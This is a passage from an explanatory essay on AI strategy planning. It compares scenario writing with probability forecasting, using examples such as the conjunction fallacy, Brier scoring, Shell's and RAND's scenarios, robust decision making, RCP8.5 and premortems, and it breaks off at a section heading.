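# Separating scenario generation from probability estimation in AI strategy work

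## The two jobs and the reasons for separating them

Scenario generation and probability estimation are both used to plan for an uncertain future. Scenario generation means finding and describing possible futures. A scenario is a described course of events, usually one of several, that its writers offer as possible but not necessarily likely. Probability estimation means stating, as a number, how likely a defined event is. Militaries and oil companies have paid for both kinds of work. People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now do both too, and often the same person does both. Planners and forecasters have long disagreed about how the two jobs fit together, and a good part of the disagreement depends on some simple probability theory.

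### A story and the events inside it

Here is a scenario of the sort such planners write, invented for the purpose and kept very short:

> In the spring of 2028, an American AI company trains a model that can do most of its researchers' work, and keeps it in-house. In August, spies copy the model's weights, the learned numbers it needs to run, and within days a foreign laboratory is running its own copy. The US government sends officials into the company with authority to stop any training run.

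Nobody could say for certain whether that paragraph had come true, at least not without an argument about how much work is "most". A question fit for a number has to pass what Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, call the clairvoyance test: a genuine clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the questioner meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. Two events from the story that come close to passing are these:

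- Event A: before 1 January 2029, the US government publicly accuses a foreign state of stealing the weights of an American company's AI model.
- Event B: before 1 January 2029, a federal law or executive order gives US officials the power to halt a training run at a private company.

Unlike the list, the paragraph puts the events in order and shows how one leads to another, since the theft is the reason the officials get involved. A planner who reads it can ask what the company should have locked up in July, a question the bare list is unlikely to prompt.

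### Degrees of belief and how to score them

The year 2028 will happen only once, so a probability for event A can't be a long-run frequency of thefts and can only be a degree of belief. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) note in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people with different knowledge may give the same event different probabilities, and that no single value is correct for all of them. Outside random sampling, probability theory requires only that each person's probabilities be consistent with one another, and does not determine their values.

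One such constraint involves conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a planner believes event A has a 10% chance, and event B has a 40% chance if A happens and a 12% chance if it does not. Then the chance of both is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. The chance of B, whether or not A happens, is that 4% plus 0.90 × 0.12, or about 15%.

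The other constraint is the conjunction rule, which is that P(A and B) is at most P(A). Every future in which both events happen is also a future in which A happens, so the combination cannot be more probable than A. A long scenario can therefore be improbable even when each step is likely. Ten steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, have a joint probability of about 35%.

A coherent set of beliefs can still be wrong, and with enough forecasts we can check its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. When forecasters gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained half the time. When they gave it less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time. Rain was more frequent when they gave it a high probability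 than when they gave it a low one, but the high probabilities were much too high.

Brier also proposed the score that forecasting tournaments now use. For n forecasts, each spread over a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes,

score = (1/n) × Σ (f − E)²

where f is the probability given to an outcome, E is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over every outcome of every forecast. Zero is perfect, and 2 is the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. Take ten days, three of them rainy, and a forecaster who puts 30% on rain every morning. Each rainy day costs (0.3 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² = 0.98, and each dry day costs 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The average is (3 × 0.98 + 7 × 0.18)/10 = 0.42. That forecaster has perfect calibration and no ability to tell one day from another. The forecaster in Brier's own example, who varied the number from day to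 day, scored 0.19 over ten such days.

Many later writers count only the "yes" outcome of a yes/no question, which halves the score and makes 1 the worst possible. In that version, someone who believes the probability is p but states q expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The choice of q doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating what they believe. Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge or bluff.

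### What detail does to a story

The scenario about the stolen weights has at least five parts. Each part makes the next easier to picture, but adding parts can only lower the probability of the whole scenario.

People do not reliably notice this, even when forecasting is their job. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations in the same year. The longer version is a special case of the shorter, yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the longer version and 0.14% for the shorter. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one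 statement, so nobody can have taken the shorter version to mean a suspension without an invasion. Both figures are tiny, and a similar pair of questions about American oil consumption produced a narrower gap, 0.36% against 0.22%.

Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the higher conditional probability then acts as an anchor when they estimate the joint one. In the AI example, the conditional probability is 40% and the joint probability is 4%.

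They also saw the opposite danger. Scenarios favour outcomes that come about through a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over outcomes that can come about in many separately unlikely ways, such as its failure. A planner who must estimate the probability of event B, and knows it only through the story of the theft, could make either mistake. Carried along by the story, she may say about 40%, which gives that future too much weight because somebody imagined it. Or she may do the arithmetic and stop at 4%, forgetting every other route to event B, such as an accident or a bill already before Congress. On the invented figures, those other routes account for 11 of event B's 15 percentage points, and her estimate leaves them out because nobody imagined them.

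### Kahn, Wack and Tetlock

Scenario work began among people who had no relevant history to consult. Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947, when, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, strategists were preparing for a kind of war that nobody had fought. RAND first tried calculation. Scoblic and Tetlock describe an early model that called for sending a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers to the Soviet Union without bombs, because the United States lacked the fissile material to arm them and the aim was only to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Kahn instead wrote scenarios, which he called "ersatz experience", a stock of artificial case histories to use where real ones were missing.

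Pierre Wack, a planner at Royal Dutch Shell's French company, knew Kahn's method and brought it into the oil business. In *Scenarios* (Wack 1985), he argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually reasonably accurate. They assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at the big shifts, when a company needs them most. In September 1972 his team showed Shell's top managers one family of scenarios in which oil producers held back supply and prices jumped, and another in which supply somehow stayed sufficient. One scenario in the second family was nicknamed "three miracles". Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves the scenario required, but only a very small chance that all of them would. Wack's team used the conjunction rule (three independent provinces at 30% each would come to 2.7%) to discredit the scenario.

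Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) report in *Living in the Futures* that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland at Shell avoided probabilistic forecasts and asked only that a scenario be plausible. American scenario planners, by contrast, came to assign degrees of likelihood. The disagreement about probabilities therefore exists within the scenario tradition, and it predates any dispute with forecasters.

Shell's reputation for scenario planning rests on the oil shock of autumn 1973, which its 1972 scenarios had placed in 1975. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the scenario archives, attributes much of that reputation to myth-making by Wack and his followers, and describes the scenarios as also a way to influence governments and the public. Wack himself records that Shell presented them to the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Scenarios written partly to persuade can still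 be good scenarios, but they are a doubtful source of probabilities.

The forecasting tradition began with a test of experts. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered more than 28,000 predictions from almost 300 specialists, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. He published the results in 2005. The specialists had trouble beating random guesses, and events they had called certain happened only 80% of the time. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, then set up a forecasting tournament with precisely worded questions, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year. Tetlock recruited numerate, open-minded volunteers, trained them in probabilistic thinking and put them in groups. By the end, according to Scoblic and Tetlock, his best performers scored 30% better than career CIA analysts with access to classified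 information.

### The proposal to combine them, and the replies

*A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2020, argues that scenario planning and forecasting each fail where the other is strong. RAND had just published four scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding", but a policymaker who must prepare for rise, fall and everything in between has learned little about where to spend money. Scenario planners can even see this breadth as a strength. In an interview, Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic accuses some of them of treating the future as if nothing could be known about it, which he regards as the opposite error to the modeller's hubris. Forecasts, by contrast, can be too narrow. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by December, but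 the policymaker wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over decades, and even someone who could see the future would need "interests" defined before answering.

Scoblic and Tetlock's remedy is to attach to each scenario a cluster of short-term questions whose answers might give early signs of which future is coming. One of their suggested questions for "Triumphant China" is whether Chinese growth in 2023 would exceed ten percent. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions, and planners watch whether the cluster as a whole moves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group in Washington, built a similar pilot project called Foretell. CSET's *Future Indices* describes how a crowd of forecasters in the project answers specific near-term questions that bear on big-picture scenarios in technology policy. *A Better Crystal Ball* argues for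 combining scenarios and forecasts from the merits of each, but includes no trial in which planners with question clusters did better than planners without them.

The International Institute of Forecasters reprinted the article with six commentaries in *FORESIGHT Issue 62* (2021). Paul Goodwin, who wrote one of them, had already argued in *Scenarios and Forecasts* (2019) that the two approaches might usefully be combined. Others, including Batchelor (2021) in *Scenarios with Probabilities for Financial Forecasting*, set out obstacles to putting probabilities on uncertain events. Tetlock and Scoblic's reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), summarises the main objection as a distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which perhaps they cannot.

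One version of the objection is that unprecedented events have no track record from which to compute a frequency. That is true, but probability as a degree of belief does not require a frequency. Whether such beliefs are useful at long range is still an open question. The 2020 article held that even the best forecasters drift towards random guessing at three to five years. Later work is more encouraging. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts of slow changes such as the redrawing of national borders. The follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), covers border forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years and reports that individual forecasters beat chance across the board. But borders seldom move, and AI does not obviously belong in the same class of slow-changing subjects.

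The objection may instead be that no set of scenarios for 2050 covers every possible future. Probabilities must add up to 100% over outcomes that are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and Brier's formula requires the same. Shell's planners avoided probabilities for this reason. Defined events mostly avoid this problem, since "B happens" and "B does not happen" cover every case. The usual fix for scenarios is to add a residual outcome, "none of the futures described", which completes the list but gives the estimator very little to reason about.

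Scoblic and Tetlock partly avoid this problem because their forecasters assign probabilities to the signposts and not to "Triumphant China" as a whole. But to conclude from a rising forecast that one future is becoming more likely, someone still has to judge how much more probable the signpost is in that future than in the others, including those nobody has written down.

Neither camp has much evidence that scenarios improve quantitative forecasts. Goodwin and Wright, in *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, argue that a scenario can make people more willing to accept a forecast by giving it a visible rationale, which is a benefit only if the forecast is good. Fildes, in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, complains that scenario builders still neglect forecasting and leave it unclear whether their scenarios are more than plausible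 stories.

### By stage, by person, by information

A team that uses both methods must still decide who does each job and when. Under separation by stage, the same people do both jobs at different times and under different instructions. For example, the team that wrote about the stolen weights returns a week later to estimate probabilities, with instructions to invent nothing. Under separation by person, one group writes the scenario and another estimates its probability. The estimators have no pride in the story, but they still read all its vivid details. Under separation by information, the estimators don't see the narrative. They receive the wording of events A and B and the relevant evidence, but not the details about August or the spies. In practice, this also requires different people, because the writers already know the story.

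Which form of separation is worth the effort depends on where the distortion comes from. If authors grow attached to their scenarios, a second group should help even when it reads the whole text. If the distortion comes from vividness, and imagining a future is enough to raise its judged probability, a second group that reads the story will make the same error, and only withholding the story will help. But withholding the story may also remove something true that the estimators would not have thought of. An estimator who sees only event B, and never thinks of theft as a route to it, will give an estimate closer to 12% than 15%.

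That last mistake is a small example of neglecting a possible future, and separating the two jobs does not obviously prevent such neglect. Estimators answer the questions they are given, so any event the scenario writers fail to imagine will be missing from the list. The Brier score cannot reveal the omission, because it measures accuracy only on questions that were asked. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for a second generation of forecasting tournaments, acknowledges this problem and recommends that organisers develop measures of question-writing skill to use alongside the usual measures of accuracy.

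## How planners build scenarios, and why many decline to give them probabilities

The standard way to write scenarios is a workshop method called intuitive logics. Wright and Cairns (2011), in *Working with Scenarios*, trace it to writers such as Peter Schwartz and to organisations such as SRI International and the Global Business Network, which developed it over several decades. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, point out that it rests on no axioms, so different practitioners teach different versions. Most versions share the steps below. In the invented example used here, a government has money for a new AI safety office and must decide what the office should be able to do.

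### From a question to four stories

The workshop begins with a focal question, which ties the exercise to a decision and a date. Planners might ask "What should our AI safety office be able to do by 2031?" rather than "How will AI develop?", which is so broad that almost anything would be relevant. They can then limit the discussion to what would change the answer.

Participants then list driving forces, meaning anything that could affect the answer. Engineers left to themselves will list mainly technological forces, so planners use checklists. The Dutch public health institute RIVM mentions one called DESTEP, which covers demographic, economic, social, technological, ecological and political forces. For the safety office, the list might include the price of chips, relations between the United States and China, public anger over lost jobs, whether AI systems take over AI research, and whether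 companies let anyone download their best models.

The group gathers related forces into clusters and draws arrows from causes to effects. Goodwin and Wright reproduce two clusters from a workshop at the mortgage business of a large European bank. One, headed "Interest only timebomb?", connects an ageing population with mortgages that borrowers have no assets to pay off.

Next comes the ranking. The group judges how much each cluster matters to the focal question and how uncertain its outcome is. Forces that matter but hold no surprises go into every story (in the example, vetting a specialist takes a year whatever happens). Forces that matter and could go either way become the axes. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* allows between one and three of these, and two is usual. Suppose the group settles on the pace of AI research, which either jumps because AI systems do most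 of it or stays roughly as it is, and on access to the strongest models, which either remain with a few companies or become free to download. Crossing the two axes gives four stories:

- **Locked labs** (fast research, few owners). Companies keep their most capable models in-house for months, and the office learns about them late or never.
- **Open season** (fast research, free downloads). Dangerous abilities reach the public within weeks, too soon for any test before release.
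- **Public utility** (steady research, few owners). A handful of firms sell dependable products, and testing becomes as routine as inspecting lifts.
- **Spare parts** (steady research, free downloads). Thousands of modified models circulate, most of them harmless.

The writers turn each of these into a story with dates, actors and causes. Finally, they choose warning signs, which are early events that would suggest the world is moving towards one of the stories. If a company disclosed that AI systems did most of the research behind its newest model, that would suggest one of the two fast stories. If the best downloadable model came within three months of the best private one on the office's own tests, that would suggest Open season or Spare parts.

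None of these steps requires a probability, and it isn't obvious what one would describe. FoAM notes that reality tends to fall across the four quadrants rather than in one. Goodwin and Wright argue that any single detailed scenario has an infinitesimal chance of coming true, and that the purpose of the set is to show the limits of what could happen.

### Two recent sets about AI

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight scenarios for the RAND paper *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They drafted the scenarios from the literature, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, then revised them. They sorted the scenarios by whether one actor leads development or several are in a tight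 race, and by whether the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or AGI development halts. In "The New '90s", a centralised effort leaves the United States dominant. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", war stops the one leading actor before it reaches AGI.

Unlike the textbook method, this one uses outcomes as columns instead of driving forces, so a writer filling in a cell starts with the ending and works out how the world could get there. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their axes are not fully independent. Cheap training, for example, increases the number of developers and also makes it harder for any one country to dominate. They looked for the scenarios with the greatest impact, including improbable ones, and say the results are "not meant to be predictions".

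The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, thought two axes were too few for AI. Its team began in August 2024 with 25 parameters and kept nine that seemed to act as separate causes, including whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding safety agreement. Treating each parameter as a yes/no question gave 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. The team ruled out those containing pairs or triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with a panel of 20 outside experts. They considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it, because they wanted policymakers to consider each possibility and the decisions leading to it. AI 2027, by contrast, pairs its scenario with forecasts of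 the key dates.

When CFG rules out one pair of answers, it removes a quarter of all combinations, or 128 of the 512. Some exclusions are close to matters of logic. If one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, the leading American company can hardly be less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival, unless the developer in front is Chinese or international. Other exclusions are guesses about politics. The team dropped every future in which Washington and Beijing race for AI supremacy before AI can greatly speed up research, because it thought governments would not yet care enough. That may be right, but it is a judgement that such a race is very unlikely, and it determined which futures readers would see.

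The team also drew graphs to make the scenarios comparable. One shows an estimated score on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI systems carry out machine-learning research. For the end of 2025, they gave their fastest scenario, Take-off, a score of 1.21, which they note was also the median prediction on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They call the graphs illustrative, but readers could not have guessed from the narratives that the scenario that looks most extreme would match the median forecast on this measure for that year.

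### The case against numbers

The best-known argument against giving scenarios probabilities is that the events have no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases to count. Goodwin and Wright compare the number of terrorist attacks in the world in a year, which past years help to predict, with the chance that the Gulf Stream will stop within 20 years, an event with no precedent. People can form a degree of belief without a frequency, but they usually need feedback to get better at it. Goodwin and Wright contrast weather forecasters, who get feedback every day, with life-insurance underwriters, who did little better than lay people in a study that Wright helped to run. An underwriter may not learn of a bad decision until a customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy. People who forecast AGI have even less feedback. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence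 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, observe that no forecast of its arrival has yet resolved, so nobody has a track record on the question.

A number can also look more exact than the thinking behind it. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A planner who sees only "2047" cannot tell that a change of wording would have moved it by 69 years. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, connects this with what the economist Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption, in which junior analysts know how shaky their sources are but send up a summary that leaves out their doubts. Popper suspects that expressing the uncertainty as probabilities can have the same effect.

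The remaining argument is that once one future has the highest number, people plan for it and neglect the others. Pavel and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" and then stop considering it. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, add that people round small probabilities down to zero. Their example is the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons but did not act because they found the plot highly unlikely. This example could also support using numbers, because an official who had to write down 1%, rather than "highly unlikely", and multiply it by the expected deaths might have found the warning harder to put aside.

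Leaving out probabilities doesn't guarantee that people will notice what is unfamiliar, either. The European bank held its workshop a few months before the American sub-prime mortgage market collapsed. Its directors used intuitive logics, which assigns no probabilities, but showed no awareness of anything that might cause such a collapse. The bank was even considering increasing its own sub-prime lending. All the participants worked for the bank, and Goodwin and Wright say nobody knows whether outsiders would have raised the subject.

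### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

A planner who declines to assign probabilities to futures still has to choose a plan. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* recommends the two-axis grid as a way to check that a policy holds up across a range of conditions. Robust decision making, a method developed by RAND researchers, turns that check into a procedure. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast, test it against many futures, often thousands from a computer model, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they revise it or compare it with other plans until they find one that does tolerably well in almost all of those futures. Popper argues that prediction fails exactly where leaders most want it, in complex systems with many options and uncertainties that are hard to express as probabilities. He recommends that analysts use their models to explore possible futures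 instead.

A small example with four futures shows the reasoning. Suppose the government can hire inspectors to work inside AI companies, build a team that responds to incidents after release, or pay for half of each. The payoffs below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented. A plan's regret in a given future is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff any plan achieves there.

| Plan | Locked labs | Open season | Public utility | Spare parts | Largest regret |
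|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 90 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Response team | 30 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Half of each | 70 | 65 | 55 | 50 | 20 |

A plan that combines half of each specialised plan is never the best, but it is never more than 20 points behind the best, whereas each specialised plan falls 60 points behind in some future. A cautious minister would choose the combined plan without asking how likely each future is.

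The same table also shows that the minister may need little forecasting. Compared with half of each, inspectors gain 20 points in Locked labs. In the other three futures they average 36.7 against 56.7, a loss of 20. If those three are equally likely, inspectors are the better choice only when Locked labs has a probability above 50%. The minister doesn't need to know whether that probability is 15% or 25%, because the decision would be the same. Practitioners of robust decision making use a form of separation by stage. They bring in probabilities at this point, after they know the plans and their weak spots, and ask only whether the dangerous conditions are likely enough to change the choice.

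### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues apply similar thinking to AGI in a March 2026 review, which synthesises existing work and presents no new data. Language models drafted most of the text under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it. The review's central recommendation is to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" rather than as point estimates to optimise around. The Pentagon plans for a war over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on how likely one is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat an early arrival of AGI in the same way, as a contingency that is plausible, serious and hard to handle.

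They still use some forecasts, rating trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific arrival dates as weak ones. They then sort policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise inside government and the ability to evaluate AI systems are worth having whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it comes soon, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense only if it comes late. For policies that depend on timing, they propose evidence that should prompt a rethink, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects unaided or the automation of more than half of AI research.

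This works well for policies that pay off in every future, but most of the hard arguments are about the other policies. On security, Sarma and colleagues tell planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early. They also concede that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Some idea of how probable the short timeline is would limit the spending, but "plausible" is too vague to provide that.

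### Where likelihood gets back in

The payoff table has the same weakness. Suppose someone at the workshop proposes a fifth future, in which a worldwide treaty requires every country to inspect every large data centre. In that future, inspectors score 95, the response team 10, and half of each 30, since half an inspectorate can't meet the treaty's terms. The largest regret for half of each rises from 20 to 65. The largest regret for inspectors stays at 60, which is now the lowest, so by this measure the minister should hire inspectors. The treaty has this effect whether its chance is one in three or one in a million, because regret is calculated without probabilities. If the group leaves the treaty out as too far-fetched, an unrecorded judgement about probability decides the outcome.

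Real scenario sets depend on judgements of this kind. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a Canadian workshop, urges governments to prepare for the full range of AI futures, but a treasury has a fixed sum to divide among those preparations. Pavel and colleagues defend their improbable scenarios by arguing that even a small chance of an enormous loss can call for a response. This expected-value argument works only if the chance is not negligible. Even the ranking step in intuitive logics relies on rough probabilities, because a group that calls a force "uncertain" believes that neither outcome is close to certain.

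Unstated judgements can go badly wrong. Montgomery and Nelson cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Kanwisher argues that planning for one led to nuclear weapons being put on hair-trigger alert, which raised the risk of an accidental war. A choice of scenarios can also become hard to reverse. Popper describes how the US armed services negotiate an official set of planning scenarios at great cost. Nobody then wants to reopen the set, and any uncertainty outside it is no longer discussed.

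Goodwin and Wright doubt that anyone can produce good probabilities for rare events, but they are clear that such probabilities would be useful. A county that has a reliable estimate of the chance of an earthquake can decide rationally how much to spend on preparing for it, even if the chance is tiny. Otherwise, it may easily spend the wrong amount.

### What readers did with RCP8.5

CFG's team drew partly on the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. In 2011 researchers published four "representative concentration pathways" for climate modellers to use. They gave none of the four a probability and warned that they were not forecasts. The highest, the well-known RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It combines a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy,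 which put it near the top of the range in the literature.

Over the following decade, many studies and the news reports about them described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more. Readers had no estimate of the pathway's probability, so they in effect supplied their own, which was much too high. In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that the pathway generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

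The lack of a probability was probably not the only reason authors chose RCP8.5. It was the only one of the four pathways that modellers had built without any climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for authors who wanted to show a world without such policy. Nobody tested the effect of the omission by giving a probability to only half the readers.

There are also serious arguments for leaving out probabilities. A physicist studying how the climate responds to heating needs a signal strong enough to stand out from natural variation, and a high-emissions pathway provides one even if it is improbable. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues wrote in 2020 that actual cumulative emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of RCP8.5, and they considered it a useful guide as far as mid-century. The deeper reason for leaving out probabilities is that emissions depend on what governments decide,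 and governments read the scenarios. In 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider warned that if experts did not estimate probabilities for an earlier set of emissions scenarios, users would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write those scenarios, replied that probabilities from the natural sciences do not apply to social choices.

Their reply is a strong argument against giving an entire pathway a single probability. It is much weaker against a conditional probability, such as the chance of reaching 8.5 watts if no government adopts any further climate policy, because the estimator no longer has to guess what the readers will decide. Sarma and colleagues ask for conditional forecasts about AI, which would estimate how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

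## Red teams, premortems and strategy games as sources of scenarios

An intuitive-logics workshop starts with outside forces and considers the plan last. Red teams, devil's advocates, premortems and role-played games usually start with a plan, or with people about to make one, and look for events that could wreck it. They suit organisations whose members may all share a blind spot, as the European bank's directors did before the sub-prime collapse. Goodwin and Wright recommend adding devil's advocacy to scenario planning, partly because internal political pressure tends to silence people who challenge the accepted view.

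### Four ways to attack a plan

Suppose the minister has split the AI safety office's money between inspectors and a response team. A red team takes that plan and works out how an opponent would beat it. Its members might play a company with something to hide, and decide to train their riskiest model in a foreign subsidiary where the inspectors have no right of entry. The minister gets back a list of attacks, and each could become a scenario. (AI companies also use "red teaming" for something else, which is trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults.)

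Devil's advocacy needs only one person, who argues against the plan regardless of her own view. She might challenge the assumption that companies will report incidents at all. The output is a list of objections and weak assumptions. Goodwin and Wright also suggest dialectical inquiry, in which a second group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate.

In a premortem, everyone on a team criticizes the plan at once. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a version in which the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working independently, people spend a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete, and the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. At one large company, an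 executive said that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. In another session, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm for planning air campaigns would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

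A role-played game starts with a situation, a cast of actors and rules for deciding what happens when their moves conflict. It produces a story that no single player wrote, along with the players' reasons for their moves. According to RAND's *A focus on gaming for research*, the idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow came from a game RAND ran in 1961.

The story and the lists don't include probabilities, but readers can easily infer one by mistake. Suppose eight of the ten officials at the safety office's premortem blame slow hiring. At best, this is evidence about what would be the cause if the plan failed. Say that slow hiring would cause 60% of failures. The chance that the plan fails because of slow hiring is then 12% if the plan has a 20% chance of failing, and 30% if it has a 50% chance. The premortem can't help anyone choose between 20% and 50%, because the leader began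 by announcing that the plan had failed.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems on national strategy, warn that news of the exercise may leak to Congress or the press and undermine support for the strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to weaken the plan. They therefore worked quietly with a trusted group and kept no written record. This secrecy protects the strategy, but it also prevents anyone outside the group from estimating how likely the imagined failures are.

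### More reasons, less confidence

Klein supports the premortem with a single 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study actually found that people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible, and that nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. A longer list is still useful to a group that wants raw material for scenarios, but it isn't evidence of better foresight.

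Gallop and Bischoff did assess quality, in a 2016 experiment that Collins describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored above 70 on both. The plan came from a real project, so the panel could also check the lists against the nasty surprises that had occurred. The premortem teams had named more of those too.

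This is the best evidence that the premortem produces useful scenarios, but it comes from one engineering project. Naming a risk that later occurred also doesn't show that the team knew how likely it was, because a team that listed every conceivable fault would name most of the ones that occurred.

Most of the other experiments measured confidence. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students, under five conditions, to evaluate a plan to lock down a campus during an H1N1 flu epidemic. According to Collins, the premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group.

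In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students rated from 0 to 100 their confidence in a university's plan to deal with a security breach by having everyone change their email password within five days. Some then explained why the plan had completely failed, others explained why it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who explained a failure, with a large effect (d = 0.81). In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the premortem in groups lost no more confidence than those who did it alone.

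A rating of confidence in a plan's success is close to a probability estimate, and these students gave theirs immediately after inventing reasons for failure. The results therefore bear on when a team should ask for numbers. If the safety office's director asks for the chance of success straight after the premortem, she will probably get a lower figure than if she had asked that morning or waited until people had suggested repairs. Some of the later rise may be justified, since the repairs improve the plan. But part of the initial fall may come just from imagining failure, which can make it seem more likely.

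Lower confidence isn't always an improvement, either. Suppose the director's estimate falls from 90% to 70%. If the true chance is 60%, the avoidable part of her expected Brier score, (q − p)², where q is her estimate and p is the true chance, falls from 0.09 to 0.01, but if the true chance is 85%, it rises from 0.0025 to 0.0225. People are often too confident about their plans, so the first case may be more common, but a technique that lowers every estimate will sometimes make a good one worse.

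There is also some evidence that the reasons people give are biased towards causes outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, run with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well, but they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results. A premortem at the safety office might therefore produce many scenarios about a hostile Congress and few about the office's own bad management. However, these participants were individuals making personal predictions,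 and in a team someone else may be willing to name the manager's mistakes.

### Assigned critics and trained analysts

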